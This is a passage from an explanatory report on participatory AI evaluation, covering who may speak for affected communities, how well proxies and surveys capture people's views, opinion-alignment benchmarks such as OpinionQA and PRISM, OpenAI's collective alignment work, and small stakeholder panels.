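Several interviewees defended limited participation as better than none. One said that taking part took two hours, and that getting 80 per cent closer to the goal was a win. Delgado and colleagues disagree that some participation is always an improvement. A consultation can take people's time without giving them any influence, or it can take the place of a more serious one. Another interviewee regretted starting with the people who were easiest to contact, because this left out the people the project most wanted to benefit.

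The pattern seems to have lasted since the paper appeared in 2023. In October 2025 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation, published its *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0*, a guide for companies and public bodies that build AI systems. ECNL still describes consultation, in which people give their views but have no control over the result, as the common form of engagement.

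### Speakers nobody elected

An organisation that accurately predicts its clients' views may still have no right to speak for them. In Pitkin's terms, it may lack both authorisation and accountability, which voters provide through elections. Political theorists have since worked out what might replace elections for charities, activists and other unelected speakers.

Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and other people accept or reject. He distinguishes the maker of the claim, the subject put forward as a representative, the object (a particular picture of the group), the referent (the actual people) and the audience. In the Indian case, the Collective Intelligence Project could be the maker and the counsellor the subject. The object would be women who want safety without a prosecution, the referent would be all the women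 with violent husbands, and the audience would be AI developers. Distinguishing the object from the referent is useful because the picture always leaves something out, and some of the actual women may well want their husbands in jail.

For Saward, the democratic legitimacy of a claim to speak for people depends on whether those people accept it over time, in conditions that let them judge it freely. An AI company's acceptance would not be enough. To meet this standard, an organisation would have to tell its clients what it was saying in their name and give them a realistic way to object. A confidential helpline would find that difficult, and its callers' silence would not show acceptance if they had never heard of the consultation.

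Laura Montanaro's "The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives" (2012) argues that people who appoint themselves as representatives can be democratically legitimate, and can even give a political presence to groups that elections neglect. But the people affected must be able to authorise them and hold them to account by means other than elections. Montanaro distinguishes these people from those who give the representative power, who may be donors or an admiring public. A helpline, for example, answers to the wrong group if its donors can withdraw their money but its callers can do nothing.

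Montanaro's account would require an organisation to show that its clients have some power over it, perhaps through votes, seats on the board or a complaints process with consequences. An independent trade union can usually show this, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights treats such unions as the legitimate representatives of workers. A charity whose clients have no vote would find it harder to show that they have such power.

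In "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners understand her words, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones often strengthen the inequality they mean to oppose. She still thinks it is sometimes right to speak for others, because staying silent can mean abandoning people who need an ally. Where possible, though, she prefers that speakers talk with others rather than for them. She asks a speaker to examine why she wants to speak, consider how her position shapes what she says, remain answerable for it, and look at its effects. An evaluator can't easily check a speaker's motives, but can check the effects by finding out whether the chatbot served the women better once the counsellor's advice was in the rubric.

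Saward and Montanaro both leave the final judgement about who speaks for a group to the people represented, but a scattered and frightened group may be unable to make that judgement. An evaluator working with such a group can still learn a great deal from an organisation, but should report the result as the organisation's advice, not as the community's agreement.

### How well stand-ins predict other people's views

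Medicine has the most direct evidence, because doctors often have to ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have wanted. In the usual experiment, patients say whether they would accept a treatment in an imagined situation, such as resuscitation during a long coma. Their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, separately guess their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

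Surrogates chosen by the patient guessed the patient's wishes no better than the next of kin did, and discussing those wishes beforehand did not improve the guesses. The finding about discussion is less settled. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with clearly better guesses, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates guessed better after listening to the patient talk about her values. Both studies were small, but they suggest that the kind of conversation may matter.

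The same team then asked whether a simple rule could replace the relatives. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, started from polls of what Americans in general want. From these they derived a rule that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. They applied it to the scenarios in the earlier studies that gave enough information. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. (Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios that qualified were easier.)

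So strangers' answers to a poll predicted patients' wishes as well as the patients' own surrogates did. This gives limited support for using surveys rather than stand-ins, because the rule assumes that each patient wants what most people want, and majorities on end-of-life care are often large. In one national survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults did not want to be kept alive in a hopeless coma, so guessing that answer for each of them would be right three times out of four. If a community divided evenly over two chatbot replies, the same method would be right only half the time.

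An organisation has to estimate only roughly how many women would say each thing, whereas a relative has to guess what one patient would say. The organisation's task is easier if its mistakes about individuals cancel out. But relatives usually know the patient far better than an organisation knows its clients.

Relatives also show how stand-ins can go from reporting someone's wishes to deciding for them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about using computer predictions of patients' wishes. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use the predictions because they decided according to the patient's best interests.

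Mistakes do not cancel out when they all lean the same way. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, even though their jobs depended on knowing what voters thought. Republicans accounted for much of the error. Republican and Democratic politicians perceived opinion differently even when they represented the same district.

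Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error comes partly from who contacts legislators. Republican citizens had been especially likely to do so, particularly when the legislator was a Republican. This explanation applies to service organisations better than the size or direction of the error does. A clinic, a helpline and a legal charity all form their idea of a community from the people who come to them, and more years of experience will not correct for those who stay away.

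Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, found that unelected American political insiders, such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, tended to assume that the public agreed with them. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, in *A comment on "The people think what I think"* (Institute for Replication), report that insiders with strong views were off by about ten percentage points. If half the public supported a policy, an insider who strongly supported it would typically guess around 60 per cent, and one who strongly opposed it around 40.

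The study's definition of this population, as quoted in Society Today's *Egocentrism in politics*, includes party activists and think-tank staff, so it covers some staff of civil-society organisations. But the insiders were estimating what the whole country thought about national policies, not what people they met every week wanted. The bias is probably stronger when an organisation campaigns on the issue than when a nurse judges which of two replies her patients would find clearer.

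AI specialists make poor stand-ins for the public because their own views are so different. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared the views of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults. It found that 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Pew did not ask the experts to guess what the public thought, so the gap does not measure how well they would predict it. The survey gives a reason not to choose an organisation for its technical knowledge, but it otherwise provides little evidence about organisations that serve a community.

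None of these studies tests whether an organisation can predict what its own clients want from an AI system. An evaluator could test this fairly easily by asking the counsellor how many of a hundred former callers would prefer the helpline number to the court order, and then asking the callers. If she says 70 and only 40 do, the evaluator should stop using her as a substitute for them on that kind of question, though her reasons may still be worth hearing.

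### Safeguards, and two attempts to use them

ECNL wrote its framework with SocietyInside and drew on more than 300 contributors. It asks developers for a purpose beyond their own interest, a process that participants can trust, and a visible effect on decisions. ECNL accepts that developers will sometimes need proxies, but it distinguishes them from the people affected. In its mapping exercise, ECNL sorts stakeholders by how much a system affects them and how much influence they have. It classes advocacy organisations as low impact and high influence, and migrants facing automated risk assessment at a border as high impact and low influence. ECNL also passes on advice from B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, who recommends engaging intermediaries such as community liaisons in addition to the affected groups, and only after them.

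Several items on ECNL's checklist would have changed how Samiksha's partners dealt with the organisations they consulted:

- Tell participants beforehand what they can and cannot change.
- Pay civil-society groups for their time as well as individuals.
- Keep a record, open to participants, of how their feedback changed the product.
- Let independent evaluators and the participants themselves judge the process.

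The organisations could have seen from an open record that their request for clarifying questions was not in the rubric. Paying them would have allowed them to spend more time on the work, although money from a developer also creates a new financial interest. The checklist's main weakness is that it mostly consists of questions developers ask themselves, with no pass mark. A developer could decide that it had included a broad range of organisations whether it had talked to three or thirty.

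ECNL tested an earlier version with Discord, a social media platform that was working on models to detect abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes five consultations between June 2024 and February 2025. Four were with digital-rights advocates or experts in AI and content moderation, and three of those took place at international gatherings. Only one, held online, was for young people. Outside grants paid for ECNL's own work, but Discord covered travel, venues and payments to participants.

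ECNL acknowledges that it could make recommendations but not decisions, and that lack of time forced it to rely heavily on partners it already had. It reports that its input influenced several product areas but does not name a specific change. An organisation that recruits through its own network also hears only from those already connected to it, just as the helpline hears only from callers.

ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes how the city consulted residents directly about a camera vehicle it was developing to scan the streets. The city surveyed 862 people, held a focus group with about 40 interested respondents, and worked through the design with a panel of 15 that included both supporters and critics of AI. It set aside €30,000 for this and required bidders for the AI contract to help residents give their views. The team recorded residents' concerns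 word for word and traced them to design decisions, or explained why it could not act on them.

Some members of the focus group asked whether the vehicle should exist at all, and the team let them discuss it. The city went ahead with the vehicle but changed its appearance, the rules on keeping data, and when, where and how often it scanned. Participants said they trusted the city more, although ECNL gives no figures and is reporting on its own framework. The process added months to the project, and ECNL leaves open whether it would work for every AI system. ECNL helped the city plan how to ask residents what they wanted, which requires much less knowledge of their views than answering for them would.

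## Public-opinion surveys

In a public-opinion survey, people answer for themselves instead of having an organisation stand in for them, and each person gets one answer. The pollster then claims that the combined answers of about a thousand people are close to what the whole population would have said.

### How a sample stands for a country

An opinion survey starts with a defined population, such as all adults or all registered voters. The pollster draws a sample from it and usually weights the answers, because some groups respond more readily than others. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's adults live in villages but only 40 per cent of the respondents do. Each villager gets a weight of 1.5 (60 divided by 40) and each town-dweller a weight of 0.67 (40 divided by 60). If 70 per cent of the villagers and 40 per cent of the town-dwellers want a chatbot to ask questions before it gives advice,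 the raw result is 52 per cent and the weighted result is 58 per cent.

Each villager's answer now counts for more than twice as much as a town-dweller's, so the pollster has given up strict equality between respondents to get the balance between groups right. Weighting works only if the villagers who answered think like those who didn't. If the only villagers in the sample own smartphones and read English, weighting gives those few people more influence without adding the views of other villagers.

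When researchers draw a probability sample, for example from a register of home addresses, they know each person's chance of selection and can use it to calculate a margin of error. An online panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for money. Pollsters can choose or weight panel members to match the census, but they don't know how likely any given person was to join. To claim that the panel represents the country, they must assume that people who join panels think like others of the same age, sex and education. The difference between the two methods is smaller in practice, because many people drawn at random refuse to answer, and pollsters use weights to correct for that too.

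Studies of chatbot behaviour mostly use online panels, which are cheaper and allow more demanding tasks. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They could get samples matched to the census only for Britain and the United States, and only by age, ethnicity and gender. Even those samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers only partly corrected the skew. For the rest of the world they ran 33 separate national studies, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English, and the overall sample leaned white, Western and educated.

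### The small-community problem

Even a perfect random sample of a country gives little information about a small community. A national sample of 1,000 would include about 20 people from a community that makes up 2 per cent of the population. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. For a share of 50 per cent, the margin is about 3 points for the whole sample and about 22 points for the 20 community members. The pollster could report only that between 28 and 72 per cent of the community prefers that answer.

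If all 20 community members in the sample switched from one reply to the other, the national result would move by two points, which is less than its margin of error. To reduce the margin of error for the community to five points, the pollster would need about 385 members, which would require a national sample of more than 19,000.

Few AI studies come close to that. In one of the largest, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), at Meta and elsewhere, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 of 60 prompts. If the countries had equal shares, each would have supplied 3,000 people, including 60 from a community that makes up 2 per cent of the population. About 20 of those 60 would have seen any given prompt, which brings the margin of error back to 22 points.

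Misidentifying members adds further error. If one in a hundred of the other 980 people in the national sample wrongly ticks the box for the community, about ten outsiders are counted with the 20 real members, making up a third of the apparent community. Surveys can also reach a small group badly in ways that no formula shows. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, cite a comparison of British surveys described as nationally representative. One put smoking among Bangladeshi women at 1 per cent and another at 6 per cent, although the results for the European majority did not differ in this way.

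Pollsters can respond by oversampling, or deliberately recruiting several hundred members of the community and then weighting their answers down to 2 per cent of the national figure. This provides a large enough sample if pollsters can find the members. But no list exists of Indian women whose husbands hit them, and an evaluator who seeks them out is already running a survey of the people affected, which needs a different design.

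### Turning answers into a model's score

The simplest way to use a survey is to put its questions to a language model and compare its answers with the public's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which introduced a test called OpinionQA. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics from guns to personal relationships. They used Pew's weights to calculate the share of the public that chose each option, and repeated the calculation for 60 demographic groups. For each model, they recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter, which gives a spread across the options rather than a single reply. They compared refusals separately.

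To compare the two spreads, they used the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one into the other. Moving one per cent of the answers by two places costs twice as much as moving it by one. With N options, the score for a question is:

score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance ÷ (N − 1))

The model's overall score is the average across questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the model's answers and the public's are at opposite ends of the scale.

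Suppose the public's answers to a question with three ordered options split 60, 30 and 10 per cent, while the model's split 90, 10 and 0. Turning the public's answers into the model's means moving 10 per cent from the third option to the second, which adds 0.1 to the distance, and 30 per cent from the second to the first, which adds 0.3. The total distance is 0.4. Dividing it by two, because there are three options, gives 0.2, and subtracting that from one gives a score of 0.8.

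Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used a different measure for GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. For each question, they calculated the proportion of respondents in each country who chose each option. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between a model's distribution of answers and a country's. To calculate that distance, they averaged the two distributions, measured how far each was from the average, and took the square root of the mean of the two results. The order of the options does not affect the score.

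The choice of measure matters more than it may seem to. In these invented cases, the second score uses base-2 logarithms.

| Public (%) | Model (%) | OpinionQA score | GlobalOpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | even thirds | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
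| 50 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options, whatever the question, gets 0.75 on the first measure and beats the more opinionated model on the second. When the public splits between two extremes, OpinionQA gives the same score to a model that chooses the middle answer and a model that chooses one extreme, while GlobalOpinionQA scores the second model higher.

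Santurkar and colleagues found that ada, an OpenAI model trained only on internet text, matched every ideological group better than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. The scores were 0.81 against 0.66 for very conservative Americans and 0.79 against 0.71 for very liberal ones. This may be partly because the later model tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer (it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time), which the scoring formula penalises even when the answer is the popular one. On most topics, the nine models' answers were about as far from the American public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers are from each other on climate change. All nine models scored poorly on representing people over 65, Mormons and the widowed.

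Anthropic's model, the only one that Durmus and colleagues tested, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking in Russian did not bring its answers closest to those of Russians. Telling it to answer as a Russian would did, but it then overshot, calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9 per cent of the time when about 31 per cent of Russians said so. (Researchers have since tried to replace poll respondents with models altogether, which requires much more of them.)

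Developers have long since replaced all these models. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean in the 21 newer models they tested, although they measured it in ordinary chatbot replies instead of poll answers.

### Whether an assistant should match the public

A perfect score would still be a strange goal for one assistant that talks to millions of people separately. If it gave the three answers in the public's proportions of 60, 30 and 10, users would hear their own view 46 per cent of the time on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If it always gave the most popular answer, 60 per cent of users would hear their own view, but its OpinionQA score would fall from 1 to 0.75. Neither policy makes sense for factual questions. If a tenth of the public believed in cutting open a snakebite, nobody would want a chatbot to recommend it to a tenth of snakebite patients.

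The questions also concern people's views on social issues rather than how an AI system should behave. A poll might find that most Indians want family disputes kept out of court, but many of the same people could still want a chatbot to tell a woman whose husband hits her that protection orders exist. A chatbot also has options that a poll respondent lacks, such as setting out several views or asking the woman what she wants.

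Santurkar and colleagues present their test as a probe rather than a goal. They warn developers against indiscriminately optimising for a closer match, since that could mean reproducing a group's racist views, and no model can match both parties on abortion. The probe is useful because a chatbot with a consistent lean could shift opinion across a whole society, and a low score for the over-65s gives its developer a reason to check how it treats them. To decide what to change, it helps to ask people directly about the chatbot's behaviour.

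### Asking people to judge the replies

PRISM's participants first rated how much various qualities mattered to them in a chatbot, and then talked to several. They started each conversation on a subject they chose, sometimes their values or something controversial, and rated up to four models' replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. PRISM collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023.

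Most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with ratings spread on both sides of an average of 54. This counts against the assumption that people generally want chatbots to share their opinions. Kirk and colleagues also found that what participants said beforehand mattered to them was only weakly related to how they later explained their choices, though the design of the task may partly explain this.

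Letting people choose their own subjects reduces the researchers' influence over the questions, but the models still write the answers. If the models all reply in much the same way, people cannot show a preference for anything else. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but researchers cannot see this difference in the data if the models write only secular replies.

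To measure the problem, the researchers had the polling company YouGov recruit samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched on age, gender, education and region. Each participant chose among four replies to an everyday request. One was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For most requests, the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression.

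People in every country varied widely along both scales. The 21 models, answering the same prompts in English, nearly all landed in the secular and self-expressive corner, in a region that covered only 41 per cent of the participants. In Hindi, some models moved towards the traditional end. The 41 per cent figure leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, so it does not measure how many people were content with what a real chatbot wrote. A language model sorted the models' replies, with an accuracy of 80 to 91 per cent on replies that the researchers had labelled themselves.

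Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking one model to write four replies together that represented diverse values, instead of drawing four independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one security-minded reply rose from 30 to 53 per cent. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, many with the participant's reasons. However, the method left the choice of what counts as diverse largely to the model. A request for diverse values might produce a religious reply and a secular one for the woman in India, neither of which includes a telephone number.

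### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

OpenAI used a survey to revise its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on contentious subjects. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. All of them could read English. About a third lived in the United States, so the other countries averaged fewer than 40 people each.

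OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which the participants had not read, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, which, as OpenAI acknowledges, probably affected how it read the rules.

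Researchers and language models then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, reproduces one adopted change. The old text allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows such content when it is written for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party.

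OpenAI turned down one larger request and postponed another. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which the company rejected because of the risk of mass targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier intentions but needed more research and safeguards first.

So the adopted change that we can read in full mainly clarified a rule, while requests to loosen the rules were postponed or not adopted. This is reasonable to defend, because a person ranking four replies to one prompt cannot see what happens when a political campaign sends a million such requests, and OpenAI notes that participants considered erotica without weighing children's safety. But it means that the public gives advice and the company may decline it. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants,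 and it concedes that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. It has continued the work, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is investing.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made greater use of participants' reasons by turning their criteria into a rubric for each of 986 prompts. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. One version of the dataset keeps every usable criterion, including contradictory ones. The other uses language models and human review to reduce each rubric to at most four popular, compatible criteria.

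In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 6, its weight is 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10, since nobody else saw it. One enthusiast therefore has nearly as much influence as 16 moderately keen people. This makes participants' influence far from equal, but it gives an unusual concern some chance of affecting the result.

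The short rubric, by contrast, often reflects the dominant views in the participant pool, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the reply to include relevant Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked. The short rubric included neither request.

They tested the rubrics on new replies to 140 prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. The scores were a weak guide to individual choices: individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores were a fair guide to the preferences of this crowd as a whole, matching its ranking of pairs of replies about 75 per cent of the time.

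### Opinions people may not have

All these studies assume that people have a preference to report. The political scientist Philip Converse questioned this in "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), using interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions every two years. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the ten in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many had no real opinion and answered anyway. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions can produce unstable answers even from people with steady views.

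Both explanations could apply to AI. A 50-state report from the Shorenstein Center, a Harvard institute that studies media and politics, found more worry about too little regulation than too much in every state, but more than a third of people were unsure about the right approach. In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 38 per cent expected more good than harm, and 18 per cent gave no opinion. Among households earning more than $200,000 a year, 60 per cent expected more good. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that views had become more negative while use had grown. People may have learned from experience, or loosely held opinions may have changed with the news, and only interviewing the same people again would show which.

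Wording most affects the answers of people who have not thought about a subject before. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without consent, as well as thousands of children, and asked how they felt. The most common response was outrage, at 34 per cent, while 13 per cent had not heard of the incident. The question is a good way to learn how people react to the news, but a poor way to learn how many were already angry about it or what rule they would want for image generators.

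People can tell which of two replies they prefer without having a view on AI regulation, so Converse's objection is weaker against PRISM than against a poll on regulation. The objection is stronger when researchers ask people to write general criteria for prompts about subjects they have never considered. Researchers could easily check this by showing some participants the same prompt a month later and reporting how often they changed their minds.

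Tahaei and colleagues object to how researchers design surveys. They reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample but used the term inconsistently. Only six had an author from the Global South, 11 had no author from the countries surveyed, and 38 did not get feedback from participants at the design stage. They argue that surveys designed this way carry Western assumptions about what the ethical issues are and treat people as sources of data. They want researchers to design the questions with the communities concerned.

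Most of these criticisms are reasons to improve surveys, and the counts alone don't show that other authors would have obtained different answers. The criticism about power is harder to address. Tahaei and colleagues place surveys on the "consultation" rung of Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, where people can give their views but cannot make anyone act on them. OpenAI's survey fits that description, and a larger or better-weighted sample would not have changed that.

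### Polls that state the cost

People often support a principle until they hear its drawbacks. Fathom (2026), an American non-profit, designed a national poll to take account of this. Respondents rated 20 principles for AI, rated some again with a drawback stated, such as verification "even if it slows innovation", and finally chose between competing principles. With the drawbacks stated, 86 per cent still called trust and verification important, and 87 per cent said the same of accountability. Eighty-three per cent supported slowing the development of the most advanced AI until people understand the risks better, but support dropped sharply when slowing down meant giving up American control to international coordination.

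Fathom concludes that support for trust and accountability barely changes. Its announcement doesn't quite establish that, because it reports the share of people who called a principle "very important" before they heard the drawbacks and "total importance" afterwards, so a shift from very to somewhat important would not show up. It also gives no figure for the sharp drop. Fathom promotes independent verification of AI products, and released the results while state legislators were considering bills to create such a system. That does not make the answers false, but Fathom chose which drawbacks to mention, and "even if it slows innovation" is easier to accept than a named service becoming more expensive or disappearing.

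Survey questions that state the costs also fail to measure how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half said that AI was moving too fast, and voters of both parties agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide its future. But AI came last among the 13 issues they said they cared about. This last finding is easier to believe than the other two because it serves the sponsor's interests less.

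People judging chatbots usually rate a desirable quality without considering its drawbacks, and an evaluator could use Fathom's method to ask about both. For example, the organisations and experts in the Samiksha project wanted replies that begin by asking for missing details. A survey could ask half the respondents whether they want the better advice this allows, even if they have to wait another message for the helpline number. The other half would hear about the wait first and then the better advice. If the two halves gave very different answers, the evaluator would know not to put either figure into a rubric.

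## Surveys and panels of stakeholders

An evaluator who wants to survey everyone with a stake in an AI system usually lacks the defined population and sampling method that a national pollster has. No register lists the people a chatbot affects, so somebody has to decide who they are, how to find them and how much weight to give each group's answers. Giving each person's answers equal weight is an obvious starting point for a national poll, but much less so for a mix of users, employees and funders.

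### Who has a stake

Designers often distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect ones, who feel its effects without using it. If a helpline for battered women runs a chatbot, the direct stakeholders are the women who write to it and the staff who run it. The indirect ones include the women's children, their husbands, the relatives they might flee to and the police. It is hard to say where such a list should end. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) notes that critics of value-sensitive design, a method that considers both kinds of stakeholder, say it expands participation to an unmanageable size.

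In practice the developer decides who counts as a stakeholder. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), the Alan Turing Institute's proposal to the Council of Europe, gives this job to the project team. While planning the system, the team identifies stakeholders, judges how salient each group is, and reflects on how its own position affects that judgement. It then chooses a goal and a method for consulting them, and later reviews its analysis with the people whose rights are at stake. Those people can correct mistakes, but any group the team overlooked will not be among them.

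The people who are easiest to reach tend to have the least to complain about. A helpline that runs a chatbot, for example, can email its staff and funders and survey anyone using the chatbot. A woman who received one bad reply and never came back is much harder to find, although her answer may be the most useful.

### Survivors' views of chatbot advice

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) included affected people in an evaluation of chatbots. The evaluation concerned abuse in which someone uses phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor, harass or control a partner. The researchers collected 1,183 questions from the research literature, Reddit and Quora, kept the 385 that met their criteria, and sampled 193 of those.

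Some of the forum questions seemed to come from people planning abuse, such as a request for spyware that works on recent iPhones. The researchers flagged 54 of the 193 questions as potentially adversarial. Anyone recruiting survivors on the same forums would have to tell them apart from people planning abuse, and both groups have a stake in what the chatbot says.

The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Experts judged 81 per cent of the replies ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60 per cent left out a critical safety warning. Eight replies to worries about spyware on a phone recommended a VPN, which does not remove spyware. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger general models, so these percentages don't describe current systems.

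The researchers also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse and asked whether they could act on the advice. Some found the replies "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and mentioned technical difficulty, cost and practical obstacles. They also warned that some replies ignored the risk of escalation. For instance, a woman who removes a tracker from her car may alert the man who put it there.

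This division of labour was sensible because the researchers needed both groups. Samiksha's workers struggled to judge whether medical answers were accurate, and a survivor may not know whether a list of 12 steps would work. But she knows better than most experts whether she could have followed the list while living with her abuser.

The survey has two limits that would be difficult to avoid. Nobody can draw a random sample of survivors, so the usual margin of error does not apply, and people willing to answer questions about past abuse may differ from those still living with it. The researchers also did not ask survivors to discuss their own situations with the chatbots, because this might have retraumatised them, so the survivors judged single replies rather than the longer conversations people have in real life.

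### Small panels with direct experience

An evaluator who wants criticism rather than percentages can consult far fewer people. The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington developed the Diverse Voices method in 2015 to improve policy documents shortly before publication. Facilitators list the direct and indirect stakeholders and choose at least three groups, favouring those who stand to lose most and are least likely to be heard elsewhere. For a paper on automated cars, the facilitators left out older people and fleet drivers because advocacy groups already spoke for both.

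Each group has its own panel of at least three people, who read the draft and discuss it for 90 minutes. The facilitators then send the author a memo that links the panel's comments to particular passages. Only one member of each panel has to belong to the group, so most of the panel can be relatives or advocates standing in for it. A disability panel on augmented reality, which overlays digital information on what a person perceives, had three members. One was blind, one was a researcher whose parents were deaf, and one worked on accessibility.

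The disability panel still found a serious flaw in the draft, which defined augmented reality as adding to the senses. A blind person might use it to replace one, for example through spoken directions. A government that thought of the technology as an extra might require it to switch off in public toilets, leaving a blind user unable to find her way around. The authors changed the definition. A panel of women said the technology could make them feel safer, because they could follow directions without staring at a phone. This surprised the facilitators, who had expected them to worry about surveillance.

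A panel of people with very low incomes objected to proposals in the automated-cars paper that would make ordinary cars more expensive or difficult to keep. One mother said she could not take two small children shopping by bus, and would drive without registration or insurance if she had to. The author agreed that some of his proposals could hurt poor people in the short term, but still defended them.

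A panel of three people can show that a problem exists, but not how many others share it. The results also depend on which groups the facilitators think to include. After the augmented-reality paper came out, some young men of colour wrote that they would not play Pokémon Go because it meant walking around unfamiliar places, possibly at night, pointing a phone at things. No panel had raised this, and the paper's lead author suggested that every future project include a panel on race.

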